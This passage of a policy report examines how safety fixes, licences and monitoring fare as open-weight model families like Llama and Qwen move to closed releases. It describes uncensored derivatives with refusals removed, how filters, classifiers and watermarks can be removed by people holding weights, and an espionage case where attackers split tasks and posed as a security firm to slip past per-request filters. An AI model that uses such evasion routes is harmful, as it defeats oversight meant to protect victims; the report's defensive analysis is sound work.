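This makes keeping an existing fine-tune look better. A company that does so has tested the exact model its customers use, whereas moving to new weights requires another training run with an uncertain result. By 2026 researchers had also spent two years studying Llama 3.1, so its failures were better known than those of any model launched that spring. A hosted successor might be safer on average but could still suddenly get worse, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

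The argument has two weak points. A test covers only the attacks that the testers knew about at the time, and people keep finding new ones. Older models may also have been less safe from the start. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found a median violation rate of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%, which suggests that age matters as well as release status. This is indirect evidence for the company's decision, because the study compares models from many developers rather than an old open model with its own hosted successor.

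Whether it is safe to stay on a fixed version depends largely on who can reach the model. The clinic program takes dictation from a few hundred doctors who have no reason to attack it, so a fixed, well-tested version is sensible as long as the notes are good enough. Strangers try new attacks every week on a public chatbot built on the same weights, so test results from 2025 would become less reliable each month.

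### How large and deep the family trees are

Many downstream developers are in this position. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. In one example, the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the other 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but their descendants extend the tree to five generations. Many trees are similarly broad and shallow, though some models are nearly 40 generations deep.

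Qwen has the most derivative models. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models on the site derive from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. Alibaba puts the number for Qwen at more than 300,000, according to a company statement reported by Fortune (2026). Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a derivative. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives mid-2025 counts of 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base and more than 200,000 that merely carried a Qwen tag.

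None of these counts includes private fine-tunes like the clinic company's, and Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that uploaders had declared. The counts are also a poor measure of use, since one model may have millions of users and another none.

Most of this activity involves small models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads and found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, a small fraction of a flagship's size. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress and repackage other people's models. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. When a developer closes its largest model but keeps publishing small ones, as Alibaba did for most of a year, the typical downloader may hardly notice. Meta's closure in April affected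 these users more, because for four months there was no small Muse model to download either.

### How licence terms fade

Developers such as Meta attach use restrictions to their weights and expect people who make derivatives to pass the restrictions on. But fine-tuning copies only the weights, so the restrictions reach the next user only if whoever uploads the new model restates them.

People who release a fine-tune or fork often change the licence terms. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from more restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people who pass on a derivative to include its terms, but when the licence changed, the child most often carried Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's use restrictions. Child models also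 had shorter model cards, on average about half the length of their parents'.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tracked licence restrictions on harmful use over several generations of derivative models. They extracted about a million links between models and their derivatives from a snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories taken in October 2025. They used a program to detect the restrictions in each model's licence text, and it reached 96% precision and 91% recall on 200 licences that an AI model and a human had labelled. The researchers then checked 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away, of 1,916 original models that carried restrictions.

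The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by about 41% with each step, a half-life of 1.31 steps. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could tell from public evidence what terms applied to 38% of models one step from the source. That share went up and down over the next few steps, then dropped to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon", the depth at which the share first falls below their chosen cutoff of 20%.

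Xu and colleagues compared this decay with ordinary software on PyPI, where programmers share Python packages and each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form. Licence strictness also fell there at first, to about half after one step, but then levelled off. This suggests that openness alone doesn't explain the decay and that better record-keeping could slow it. In a simulation, declaring a licence for half of the models that had no clear one moved the horizon only from 7 steps to an average of 8.5, while doing so for three quarters moved it to about 20.

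The study measures visible restrictions, but a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. Most derivatives are also within a few steps of their source, far short of the horizon. Still, a closed successor could make the problem worse. If Meta stops publishing new weights, people who want to keep improving Llama will build on each other's derivatives, and the active models will move further from the original terms. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

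A company thinking of joining a fork should trace the model back to its base and read the base model's licence, because an Apache 2.0 label on a fork of Llama may be wrong.

### Derivatives with refusals removed

Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose and publish the result, often under the label "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for keywords, crawled the accounts of known producers and had an AI model sort 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges with other models. The producers and the people who copy their work are mostly different groups, and three accounts made 52% of the copies.

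This copying keeps the models available, just as copies of WizardLM 2 survived after Microsoft deleted it. The account behind 936 of the copies has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected the data.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. The number added each month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. The two studies searched and sorted models differently, so their similar totals don't mean that growth has stopped. 10a Labs found that the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025.

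10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used these models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest were ambiguous, and many were general chatbots. Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to track where open-weight models spread and what effects they have, so the counts are much better evidence of supply than of damage.

Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored models, based on combining the shares that 10a Labs gives. Closing a successor leaves all of these models in place. It may not slow the release of new ones either, since the most common size is 3 to 8 billion parameters and developers that close a flagship often keep publishing models of that size. Alibaba's record is consistent with this. The Chinese share of new uncensored repositories, most of it Qwen, reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and then stayed between 43% and 51%, although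 Alibaba closed its flagships that September. The data don't cover Meta's case, because the count ended a month before Muse Spark appeared.

A closed successor keeps its own weights, and its greater abilities, out of this supply, which is a real gain as long as no open model of similar ability exists. Before the clinic company joins a fork, it also has to check the fork's ancestry, because a merge may have included an uncensored model.

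### Whether users left after the closures

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of what downstream developers did when a model family switched to closed releases. The only evidence is usage trends, which don't show a mass departure.

People kept making derivatives of Qwen's open models while Qwen's best models were closed. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. Nearly all of that period came before Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max. The small open models were apparently enough for most people who make derivatives. The number might have been higher with an open flagship, but no one can tell from the trend alone.

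Llama's users had begun to leave well before Meta closed anything. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, found that Meta's share of the text processed on inference platforms (services that run models for customers) peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. By August 2025, eight months before Meta released the closed model Muse Spark, that share was zero. Chinese models had taken Llama's place after the release of Llama 4. A chart of Llama's decline that started in 2026 could easily make the closure look like the cause.

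Many others seem to have stayed on old weights. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025. But downloads are a poor measure of continued use. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. They give the example of a tool that downloads one small Meta model every time it runs its own tests.

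The two figures for Llama probably differ because people use the models in different ways. A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company can often switch by changing a name in their code. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that new open families often reached large-scale use within weeks. Someone with a fine-tune has more reason to stay, because switching means training and testing again. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, so its figures probably overstate how quickly other users switch.

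A proper study would also have to allow for the normal decline in new derivatives as a model ages. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model family trees grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. New derivatives of Llama 3.1 would therefore have tailed off by 2026 even if Meta had kept publishing its best weights.

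## How safety fixes reach existing copies

People who stay on old weights also keep any weakness that someone later finds in them. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in many places at once. If a researcher published a phrase that made Llama 3.1 8B stop refusing harmful requests, the clinic company would want a fix, and so would everyone else with a model built on the same weights.

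### The route of a fix

With a hosted model, the developer reproduces an attack and then adds a filter, rewords the standing instructions sent with each request, or trains new weights, which takes longer. It tests the change and loads it onto its servers, and every customer's next request goes to the repaired model. Customers may never learn that something changed. The developer can also repair customers' fine-tuned models.

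With an open-weight model, several groups of people have to act in turn:

1. The developer trains corrected weights and publishes them as a new version.
2. Hosting companies and people who run the model themselves replace their files. Anyone who distributes compressed copies has to compress the new version.
3. The maker of each fine-tune rebuilds it on the new weights, or adjusts the old one, and tests the result.
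4. Anyone who built on that fine-tune waits for its maker to finish, then does the same work again.

Tse and colleagues note that downstream developers may not adopt an update. The developer of a fine-tuned model may have lost interest or no longer have the training data. Publishing a fix can also alert attackers to a flaw that remains in copies that haven't been updated, a familiar problem with ordinary software.

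### How adoption shrinks from step to step

An example with invented numbers shows how few models a fix can reach when it has to pass from each model to its derivatives. A base model has 1,000 direct fine-tunes, each with two derivatives, for a total of 3,000 models. The developer publishes a fix, and 30% of maintainers adopt it at each step. That repairs 300 direct fine-tunes and 180 of their 600 derivatives. The other 1,400 derivatives have unrepaired parents, so their maintainers have no fix to adopt. In total, 480 of the 3,000 models, or 16%, get the fix.

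If *a* is the adoption rate and each fine-tune has *k* derivatives, the repaired share is (*a* + *ka*²) / (1 + *k*). The table shows this share for other adoption rates and includes two cases where the formula doesn't hold.

| Invented case | Direct fine-tunes repaired, of 1,000 | Derivatives repaired, of 2,000 | Share of all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, 30% adoption at each step | 300 | 180 | 16% |
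| New weights, 50% adoption at each step | 500 | 500 | 33% |
| New weights, 90% adoption at each step | 900 | 1,620 | 84% |
| A patch that works on any descendant, 30% adoption | 300 | 600 | 30% |
| A fix that exists only in a closed version | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The adoption rate is unknown. The nearest evidence is the decay of licence restrictions on Hugging Face, where about 59% survive each step. Keeping a restriction only requires copying text, whereas adopting a fix requires training and testing, so a rate of 30% is plausible but a guess. In real family trees most fine-tunes have no derivatives, which would bring the repaired share closer to 30%. Counting models also ignores how many people use each one. If a few popular fine-tunes serve most users and their makers update quickly, most users are protected even if most fine-tunes remain unrepaired.

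### When only the closed successor gets the fix

A developer that has moved to a closed successor may keep finding and fixing weaknesses, but those fixes are for weights the public doesn't have. Any safety improvements in Meta's summer updates to Muse Spark reached people who used the service, but the clinic company could not have applied them to Llama 3.1.

Publishing the successor later doesn't solve this. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, but it is a different model and doesn't correct the weights the company runs.

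It is unclear whether Meta has issued any safety fix since April 2026 for Llama or for Llama Guard, its separate classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The old Llama weights stayed available, but Meta could keep them online without maintaining them. Meta released the fourth version of Llama Guard in April 2025, a year before it closed its flagship model.

### Stable Diffusion: a published fix that users avoided

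Even when a developer publishes a fix, people may refuse it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, came out between August and October 2022. They were trained on images from the web that included pornography and, as researchers later found, child sexual abuse material. The models came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone running them could switch it off by editing the code, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

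That November, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult images out of its training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content. The same release replaced the component that interprets prompts, so requests for a particular artist's style no longer worked as before. Users who wanted the model trained on filtered data had to accept this unrelated change too. Many objected to one or the other, and a community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models.

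Kamachee and colleagues later counted derivatives with adult tags on the platform Civitai and found 37,075 for the 1.x versions and 186 for the 2.x versions. They take this as evidence that filtering training data reduces sexual use, but acknowledge that other changes or users' preferences may have contributed.

The ratio of adult to other derivatives was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies roughly 76,000 other derivatives for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x. The proportion of adult models fell, but the huge gap in their number seems to have a less encouraging main cause, which is that people could keep using version 1.5 and built very little of any kind on version 2.

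Stability AI then weakened the fix in version 2.1, which it made by training 2.0 further with a much more lenient filter, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023). Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company resumed training on sexual images with its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023. They counted 19,015 adult derivatives of SDXL.

Version 1.5 stayed in use. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that an older Stable Diffusion model was still part of many applications and was the most popular one for explicit imagery. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

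Runway, the company that created Stable Diffusion 1.5, hosted the model's official Hugging Face page until it disappeared in August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had downloaded the model more than six million times in the preceding month. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page, and Runway did not explain. Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives.

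Stable Diffusion v1.5 was also back on Hugging Face by 7 September, uploaded by a community account that describes its models as "legacy" and "deprecated". *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put the model's downloads on the site at more than three million a month. In November 2025, Hugging Face still showed 2.36 million monthly downloads for the community copy. Another archival copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026.

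Downloads fell by more than half after the official page disappeared, but the removal may not have caused the drop. The model was ageing and had newer competitors, and download counts include an unknown share of automated downloads.

The missing page also gave users no safety warning. In July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the error for a licence problem and asked for access. Another user replied with a link to the community copy, which has the same content.

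### WizardLM-2: a withdrawal with no replacement

When Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 in April 2024, nobody had shown that the model was harmful. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had missed a toxicity test and was quickly completing it. In June 2026, the WizardLM account on Hugging Face listed no public models, which suggests that the team never re-released a tested version, at least not there. People with copies had no corrected model to switch to.

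The hosting company OctoAI had added WizardLM-2 to its service, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", just before Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI kept it available and had the testing firm Vijil evaluate it. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the model Microsoft had built it from.

OctoAI was promoting access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result. The test mostly covered insults, profanity and similar language. It included only 50 adversarial attacks, on which WizardLM-2 scored 96% and Mixtral 100%. Still, the copies were probably no more toxic than Mixtral, which Mistral had never withdrawn. The people who rushed to copy WizardLM-2 couldn't have known this, and some wanted it because they assumed it was toxic.

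Copies remained easy to find for years. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a re-upload of the largest published version, showed 9,808 monthly downloads in July 2026. People without suitable hardware could rent the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, where hosting companies served it for 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives 18 November 2026 as the last date any provider did so. The model was very old by then, and providers more likely stopped for lack of demand than because Microsoft had withdrawn it.

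### Repairs that don't depend on the developer

The clinic company can respond to a safety problem without waiting for Meta, for example by adding a separate safety classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The classifier runs outside the model, so the company can update it against a new attack without changing its fine-tune. The company can also use another developer's classifier. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, it could respond to some problems by rewriting the policy that the classifier applies.

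A classifier is as easy to switch off as Stable Diffusion's filter, but Tse and colleagues still see value in classifiers because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. These tools suit an operator like the clinic company, which controls its own server and wants the protection.

Another option is to carry a change in weights from one version to another. Suppose a developer corrects the base weights *W* and publishes the result as *W′*. Adding the fix, *W′* − *W*, to a low-rank fine-tune, *W* + *BA*, gives *W′* + *BA*, so the fine-tune's maker can apply the fix without training again. However, *BA* was trained on *W* and may behave differently with *W′*, so the maker has to repeat the tests. The method also requires *W′*, which the developer keeps private in a closed release, and the two versions must have weight matrices of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B and Muse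 Spark Open are far too different for this method.

Outsiders can make a patch from the old base model alone. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes one method. The researchers run a safety-trained base model on contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and find the direction in its internal activity that separates the two kinds. They turn this direction into a small change in weights, which people can add to any fine-tune of the same base and remove if it causes trouble.

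The researchers tested the patch on eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower than that model on safety. The patch raised the average by about 8.5 points, so the patched models were, on average, safer than the original. But two of the eight models account for about four-fifths of the safety loss, and one of those is the raw Llama model from before instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune. The typical fine-tune in the group therefore had less to repair than the average suggests. On relatives of Qwen3 1.7B, gains in safety came with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability. The researchers do not claim that the patch withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

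*TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) trained a patch to undo deliberate damage to a model's safety. Older methods make an unsafe copy of the base model and subtract its weights from the original, which gives a patch for one degree of damage. *TRACE* instead damaged the base model a little at a time, using a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. After each step, it froze the damaged model and adjusted a low-rank patch so that the model refused harmful requests again while still doing ordinary tasks. The final patch therefore had to work on both lightly and heavily damaged versions.

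After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, an older subtraction method called RESTA raised its share of safe answers from 18% to 99%. After fine-tuning on a different set of 500, RESTA raised the share only from 10% to 15%. The new patch reached 100% in both cases. In tests that combined harmful data with ordinary tasks, the patch kept safety at 94% or higher on both Llama and a newer Qwen model, and task accuracy changed by less than two points. Applying the patch took about half a second per fine-tune.

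These results come from a setting that favours the defender. Li and colleagues assume that a provider hosts the fine-tuned models and keeps the weights and the patch private, so customers can't remove the patch. Someone with downloaded weights could skip it. Still, the researchers built the patch for Llama without Meta's help, so some repair of an old model can continue even if its successor is closed. Both patches are designed to strengthen refusals, though, and fixing a different kind of weakness might require new training data and a team willing to maintain the model.

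### Notices through hosting platforms

Someone also has to tell the makers of fine-tunes that a fix exists. Hugging Face knows which models declare a given parent, so it could put a warning on their pages and write to their owners. A warning about Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have helped aki0327 more than a missing page did. Such warnings would not reach private copies or models with no declared parent, although Tse and colleagues describe methods that can infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. Customers could miss even a well-publicised warning, as OctoAI's choice of name for WizardLM-2 shows.

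Platforms could also look for copies of a withdrawn model. In 2023, Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety organisation Thorn proposed identifying them by digital signatures, as companies already do with abusive images, and said nobody was yet doing this for models. An ordinary file signature would find exact copies but miss compressed or fine-tuned versions.

Removing a model also depends on other platforms removing it. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

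### What a hosted fix can break

A hosted fix reaches every customer, including those whose software relied on the old behaviour. Suppose the clinic company had moved to a hosted model, and the provider then made the model more cautious about drugs. The next morning, some notes might contain a warning where the dosage should be. The company could spend days looking for the fault in its own code, even though it had changed nothing.

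A bad update to a hosted model reaches users as fast as a safety fix does, as OpenAI's customers found with GPT-4o in 2025. If Stable Diffusion had been available only as a service, version 2 would have made prompts that name artists work worse for everyone on the same day. Because the weights were open, users could reject that change, but they could also reject version 2's safety fix.

Some hosts warn customers that a model may change. OctoAI labelled its WizardLM-2 service experimental and said it would keep changing the model behind that name. Many API providers also sell dated versions, which they promise not to change until an announced shutdown date. A customer on a dated version may miss improvements to the weights, much like someone who downloaded the model. But the provider can still filter the traffic, and the shutdown eventually forces the customer to move.

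### Support periods

Developers of open-weight models can't shut down old copies, but they could say how long they will maintain each model. Long-term releases of the operating system Ubuntu, for example, come with five years of standard security updates. The developer of a base model could similarly promise to test it against new attacks, publish corrected weights of the same size and update any matching safety classifier until a stated date. To help people in the position of Llama's users in April 2026, the promise would have to hold even if the next version were closed.

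Current terms offer much less. Developers who release a model under the Apache 2.0 licence supply it "as is", without any warranty. Alibaba promised to keep publishing smaller models, but that promise did not cover repairs to old ones.

An end date would also tell companies when to budget for a move. But a support period covers only the developer's part of the work. In the example with 30% adoption, 84% of the models would still have the flaw even if the developer kept its promise in full.

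## What developers can monitor as versions alternate

Before a developer can fix a weakness, it has to learn that people are exploiting it. The developer can search its own records when it hosts the model, but once people have the weights, it relies mostly on what others notice and choose to report.

### How a hosted service finds abuse

The provider of a hosted model can store each prompt and answer, when they were sent, and any tools the model used. It can link these records to an account with a payment method and a network address. How much it keeps depends on its privacy terms and its contracts with business customers.

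Providers can't read every request, so they generally use a classifier that costs little to run to score each one, and look closely only at those it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A classifier that catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will flag 900 abusive requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider banned everyone it flagged, most of them would be innocent customers. Instead, a larger model or a human analyst can examine the rest of the account's activity. If the review confirms the abuse, the provider can ban the account and look for others that share its payment card or network address. The banned person can sign up again under another name, but has to avoid the same checks each time.

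Developers publish some of what they find in threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security firm. A filter that judged one request at a time could easily have let these requests through. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

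If the attackers had run downloaded weights, the developer would have had no records from which to reconstruct either case. Saxe cites both cases in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* and argues that open models as capable as GLM-5.2 let attackers run such operations in private. This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't show that any attackers have switched to open models.

Threat reports are good evidence that particular kinds of abuse happen, but companies can report only what they can see, so the reports don't reliably show how much abuse there is or where most of it takes place. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail remains limited.

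### What hosted monitoring misses

A provider with full logs can still miss a lot. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; AI 800-4), a survey of what practitioners find hard about monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in spring 2025 with more than 250 participants. It doesn't estimate how much abuse escapes detection.

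Some difficulties come from having too little context. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises patterns across many conversations without exposing individual users, but Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can't definitively determine what someone intends. For example, a request to explain a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the person repairing it.

The way companies sell models also limits what developers can monitor. When a business builds a closed model into its own product, the developer may see requests from one customer and know nothing about the thousands of people behind them. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless these businesses monitor use and share what they learn. The businesses may be unable to share it because their logs contain personal data or because they have promised their own customers privacy.

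Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that many organisations weren't monitoring for violations of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. So although a closed release lets a developer monitor use, outsiders can't assume that the developer does so fully.

### What remains visible once weights are public

Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier to monitoring. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer trace a given case of misuse to its source. The developer still has some indirect signals, but their reliability varies a lot.

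| Signal | What the developer can learn | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Rough interest in a model | Poor as a measure of use, since they include automated downloads and miss copies that people pass on |
| Public derivatives | What people have built, including versions without refusals | Good for supply; no evidence of use, and no view of private models |
| Reports from hosting firms | Abuse by customers who rent the model | Good where a firm looks and reports; no view of people with their own hardware |
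| Scans for exposed servers | Which models some privately run servers hold | Good for the servers they find, which careful operators keep hidden |
| Abuse of similar hosted models | Which kinds of misuse to expect | Fair for kinds, poor for amounts |
| Watermarks in outputs | Whether a text or image came from a certain model | Poor against anyone who controls the software |
| Fingerprints in weights | Whether a model descends from a known one | Fair, until someone tries to remove them |

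Hosting firms are by far the best placed to monitor how an open model is used. Together AI and Groq, which host Muse Spark Open, can log requests and ban customers much as Meta can on its own service. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main places left for checking customers' identities and monitoring use. But Meta learns only what the hosting firms tell it, and a customer banned by one firm can go to another.

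Scans work because many people run models with software that answers requests over a network, and some leave it open to the internet by mistake. A researcher can send a short query to millions of addresses and record which models reply. This finds hobbyists and careless companies, but a competent attacker would put the server behind a password, and the scan would miss it. Scans are therefore least informative about the people who matter most for safety. Even when a server answers, it usually reveals which model it runs but not what the model is used for.

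Tse and colleagues also suggest using abuse on comparable hosted systems to infer what people do with downloaded ones. A developer that alternates is well placed to do this because it can study the logs of its own closed version. But people who avoid hosted services may want different things from those who use them, and Tse and colleagues offer no data on how well the inference works.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

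A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common method for text, a secret key and the preceding fragment determine how the vocabulary is split into a green half and a red half. The program that picks the next fragment slightly favours green ones, and the split changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can later count the green fragments. In text without a watermark, about *T*/2 of *T* fragments are green, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. If 130 fragments in a text of 200 are green, that is 30 more than expected, or about 4.2 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 50,000 texts of that length would have so many green fragments without a watermark.

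On a hosted service, the provider runs the program that picks fragments, so users can't switch the watermark off, although they can reword the text afterwards. People with the weights can avoid the watermark by using a different program. Researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

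Fingerprints identify a model rather than its output. A developer can train a model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret prompt. If a website later offers an unnamed chatbot, the developer can send it the prompt and check the reply. Other methods infer a model's ancestry from its weights, so they need access to them. People can also defeat fingerprints with some effort. Tse and colleagues still value them because they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators after an incident. A fingerprint might show that a fraud website runs a descendant of Qwen, but it wouldn't identify the site's customers.

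Watermarks could be particularly useful to a developer that offers hosted and open versions of nearly the same model. If Meta gave the two versions of Muse Spark 1.2 different watermarks, staff who found the hosted version's watermark in a text would know that the account responsible was in their logs. They could conclude very little from finding no watermark, since the text might come from an altered copy of the model, a different company's model or a person.

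### After a closure

After Meta closed its flagship model in April 2026, it could monitor everyone who used Muse Spark but not people who used Llama. Anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep using Llama 4, the last open version, or download a stronger open model from another developer. Meta could therefore monitor determined misusers only when they needed a capability that Muse Spark had and no open model did.

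It would also reach people who don't try to avoid monitoring, and there may be many of them. The criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 report used a hosted service although capable open models were available. Criminals also value convenience, and some probably don't expect to be monitored.

Switching to a closed release can also make abuse appear to rise. Meta's figures never included people who misused Llama on their own machines. If some of them moved to Muse Spark because it is more capable, Meta would start to detect them, and its next threat report could show a jump even if total abuse hadn't changed.

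### After an opening

Publishing weights has the opposite effect on the figures. A developer sees only the total number of misusers it detects, *N* × *h* × *d*, and not the individual factors. Here *N* is the number of misusers, *h* is the share who use the hosted service and *d* is the share of those whom the developer catches.

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and the developer catches 40% of them, or 400. It then publishes the weights. The number of misusers grows to 1,200, and half of them run the model privately. The developer still catches 40% of the 600 who use the hosted model, or 240. Detected misuse has fallen by 40% while actual misuse has risen by 20%. These numbers are also invented, but a real developer could not use its own logs to rule out a similar pattern.

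The most careful misusers have the most reason to leave, so those who stay may be easier to catch. *d* would then rise, and the monitoring would look better.

A better measure would start from the victims. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools, which may show which model the attacker used and whether it was hosted. Police forces and security firms could collect such cases regardless of whose logs they appear in. No public study seems to have used this method to track misusers from a hosted version to an open one.

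### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who avoids monitoring by using an open model gives up whatever the best closed models can do that the best open ones can't. The larger this gap in capability, the more a closed release helps a developer monitor misusers. The relevant comparison is with the best open model from any developer, since misusers have no reason to stay within one family.

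Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, which is the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of the earlier closed model it matches. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cyber ability on 17 July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two open models from that year, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February, so its lag was four months. V4-Pro's lag was five months.

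AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

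Others have used broader measures. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task a model can complete half the time. For each leading open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. For cyber ability alone, Epoch AI's more recent figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated it in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

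| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | Fitted across models | 4.4 months |
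| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

AISI and Barry used different tests, so the table doesn't show that the cyber gap widened between July and October. The lag in days also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. The lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model, which a developer of closed models can't control.

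A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, and open models lag by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, give a factor of 1.74. With a doubling time of three months, the same lag would give a factor of about 2.8.

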